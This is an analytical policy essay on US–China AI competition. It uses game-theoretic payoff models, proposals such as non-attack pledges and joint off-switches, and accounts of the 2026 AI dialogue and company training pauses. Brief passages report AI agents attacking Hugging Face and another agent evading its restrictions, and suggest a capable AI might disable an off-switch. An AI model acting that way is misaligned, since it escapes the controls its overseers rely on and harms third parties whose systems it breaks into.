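| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |

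When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side, here 16, is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. When c is 20, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, so restraint can last. But if the rival accelerates, the country still does best to accelerate too.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent (16/20) sure that its rival will too. If c were 40, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. A government can therefore make restraint easier by earning more trust or by persuading its rival that racing is more dangerous than the rival had thought.

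Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with smaller returns in the rounds before it does. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Suppose c is 10, and each country gets 5 in a round if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 6. The threat deters both from accelerating until AGI is more than about 62 per cent likely to arrive in the next round. After that, the punishment would probably come too late to matter. The threat also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

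Neither country in this model can sabotage the other. Each knows the other's payoffs and they judge the risks alike, so each is uncertain only about what its rival will do. Root's games include sabotage, and in them the shared dangers that make cooperation possible have much the same effect as a larger c. If the two models are right, joint work on testing dangerous AI may encourage restraint more than declarations of goodwill would.

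### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would make this promise official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make the country more resilient. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

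Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. He says most reports agree that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and don't perceive a decisive disadvantage approaching. Fairly mild reassurance might then be enough. He accepts that the two sides trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats promises as a base for further measures.

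The promise not to attack is weak as a costly signal because the United States is ahead and so has less reason to attack Chinese AI than China has to attack American AI. The promise also does little to ease the fear that the United States will become dominant without attacking anyone.

Restraint in using AI is more persuasive. If an American AI found flaws in Chinese networks and Washington reported them instead of exploiting them, it would give up an advantage that a state seeking dominance would want. But a state that expected a much greater advantage next year could give up this one and still be seeking dominance.

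Other parts of the plan could undo some of the reassurance. For Mazarr, resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry, which could alarm Beijing as much as AGI Rideout might. He would reply that resilience reduces the need for trust, which is a good answer if AI progress is as gradual as he expects.

### Promises to share the benefits

Hendrycks has suggested that rivals might permit a superintelligence if its developer clearly shared the benefits. In the RAND model, if the winner had to give the loser 20 of its 100, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. Each country would then need to be only 40 per cent sure of the other's restraint if c were 20, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear if c were 10.

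However, a country that had just become dominant could keep everything. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and place atomic energy under an international authority, but only once a system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

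An offer is more credible if the leader hands over something now that it cannot easily take back, such as advanced chips on the rival's territory. In the worked example of the exposure window, the rival valued life under the leader's dominance at 10. If assets already handed over raised this value to 25, bombing would never be worthwhile for the rival, and it would need to be 40 per cent sure of the danger before trying covert sabotage.

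American policy has been moving the other way. Trump said on November 20 that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Advanced chips could also help China race, which gives American officials who distrust Beijing a reason to withhold them.

### A pledge not to attack AI sites

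India and Pakistan have a pledge of this kind for nuclear installations. On December 31, 1988, each promised not to attack the other's reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites, or help anyone else attack them. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. They don't publish the lists, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

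The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities shows that bitter enemies can keep a narrow promise for decades. It is a less encouraging precedent for AI, because India gave up an option that had already lost much of its value. India had considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but by the end of 1988 Pakistan could probably already build a bomb. Under a similar pledge, China would give up the option of attacking American AI projects while an attack might still stop them.

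A written pledge could still make an attack less attractive, because the attacker would also lose the trust of other governments. In the worked example, the rival lost 20 by bombing and could gain at most 24. If breaking a treaty added 4 to the loss, bombing would no longer be worthwhile even for a rival certain of the danger. The pledge would do less to prevent covert sabotage, which a government could deny.

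The most practical version of the pledge would probably ban only physical attacks, and only on sites that each country had listed. Either government could easily see whether the other had broken it. Developers would have some reason to declare their data centers, because undeclared ones would have no protection. Supporters of MAIM could accept the pledge, since they consider bombing largely unnecessary. But it would be a poor signal of good intentions, because a state racing for dominance would also want its data centers protected.

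### A joint off-switch

A joint off-switch would let either government halt both countries' most advanced AI projects without attacking anything. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest such switches, and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy also includes one. The Thor missiles that the United States placed in Britain from 1958 are a partial precedent. A British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a missile could be launched with its nuclear warhead. But the two countries were allies, and neither was trying to restrain the other's own weapons.

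A state could send a strong signal that it isn't seeking dominance by giving its rival a working switch to stop the state's own AI project. A state seeking dominance could hardly let its rival stop the project at the decisive moment, but one that only wanted safe and useful AI might tolerate an occasional delay.

But the rival would use the switch often. Suppose the rival loses 3 by pressing it, because its own project stops as well, and pressing it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the leader's dominance. With 40 at stake, the rival should press it once it is more than about 8 per cent sure of the danger. Frequent halts would be far better than frequent sabotage, but few governments would let a competitor interrupt their most valuable industry on such weak suspicion. The two could agree to limit each halt to a few weeks, while inspectors examined the complaint.

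The switch would also work only on declared chips, so a government could keep a copy of its model and a hidden data center. Hackers might trigger the switch, and a highly capable AI might disable it. No two rivals have built anything like it.

### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026, just before Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, but officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

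When China and the US announced the AI incident channel on September 25, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, said the real questions were how the text defined an "incident" and "who sits at each end" of the line.

People involved in China's negotiations told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that there had been very little time in September and that the details would have to wait until November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

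US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on November 10 that it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If the RAND models are right, this exchange may be the most useful item on the agenda, because two governments that test for the same dangers are more likely to agree about them.

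Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He had previously opposed such limits. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

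Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions is not very definite. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement from their meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

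The next formal round of the AI dialogue was due by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but it is not clear whether the meeting took place. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, had argued three days earlier that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules would commit each government to restraining its own companies, which a channel for reporting accidents does not do.

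### Pauses and evaluators at American companies

American companies made bigger sacrifices than either government did in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent had evaded its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

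These pauses slow the companies down in a close race, so they are evidence that the companies will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They are much weaker evidence that the companies do not seek dominance, because a company that did would also stop to repair agents it could not control. China also could not easily confirm a pause from outside, because a data center that has stopped training can use just as much electricity to serve customers.

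In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on September 12 for slower AI progress. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

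Embedded evaluators could confirm that a pause was real. But Beijing might not believe evaluators whom American companies had invited, particularly when they cannot publish much of the evidence, as METR found at Anthropic. Chinese or jointly appointed evaluators would be more convincing, but they would also see more of what the companies want to keep secret.

| Measure | Could the other government verify it? | Does it bind a government? |
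|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | It can test the line, but not the truth of a message | As a political promise, with no published terms |
| Human role in military decisions | No | Only as a spoken understanding |
| "Joint guardrails" | There is nothing yet to verify | Not yet |
| Company pauses | Barely, from outside | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by trusting their reports | No |

The last two would reassure China more if American law required them. Without such a law, a company can resume training whenever it likes, and the US government might press it to do so if China seemed to be catching up.

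### What a hotline can do

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, using teleprinters so that translators would have a written text. The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israel, then at war with the Arab states, attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. American carriers sent aircraft towards the area, and President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders that the planes were only going to investigate.

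Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to warn that Moscow might take military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria. A hotline can therefore carry a threat as quickly as a reassurance, and it doesn't ensure that either side tells the truth. When Jimmy Carter used the line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help.

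The usual problem with crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has been getting China to answer. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing tends to treat such conversations as a sign of good relations, so it withholds them when it is angry, even though they would be most useful then.

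Routine contact may help in a crisis. India and Pakistan's directors of military operations normally speak every week, and in May 2025 they agreed on a ceasefire by telephone. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for the same kind of regular contact on AI. The American and Chinese militaries have recently been talking more. The Korea Times reports that they met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has made slow progress, partly because American officials disagree about it.

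An AI channel would be most useful if one country's agents broke into the other's systems by accident. A warning before the victim noticed would be far more convincing than a denial afterwards, because a saboteur would not reveal its own operation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when each promised to notify the other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

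Governments can give such a warning only if their companies warn them first. California, one of the few places with a legal deadline, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a deadline doesn't help if a company doesn't know what its agents have done. OpenAI, for example, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had disclosed it.
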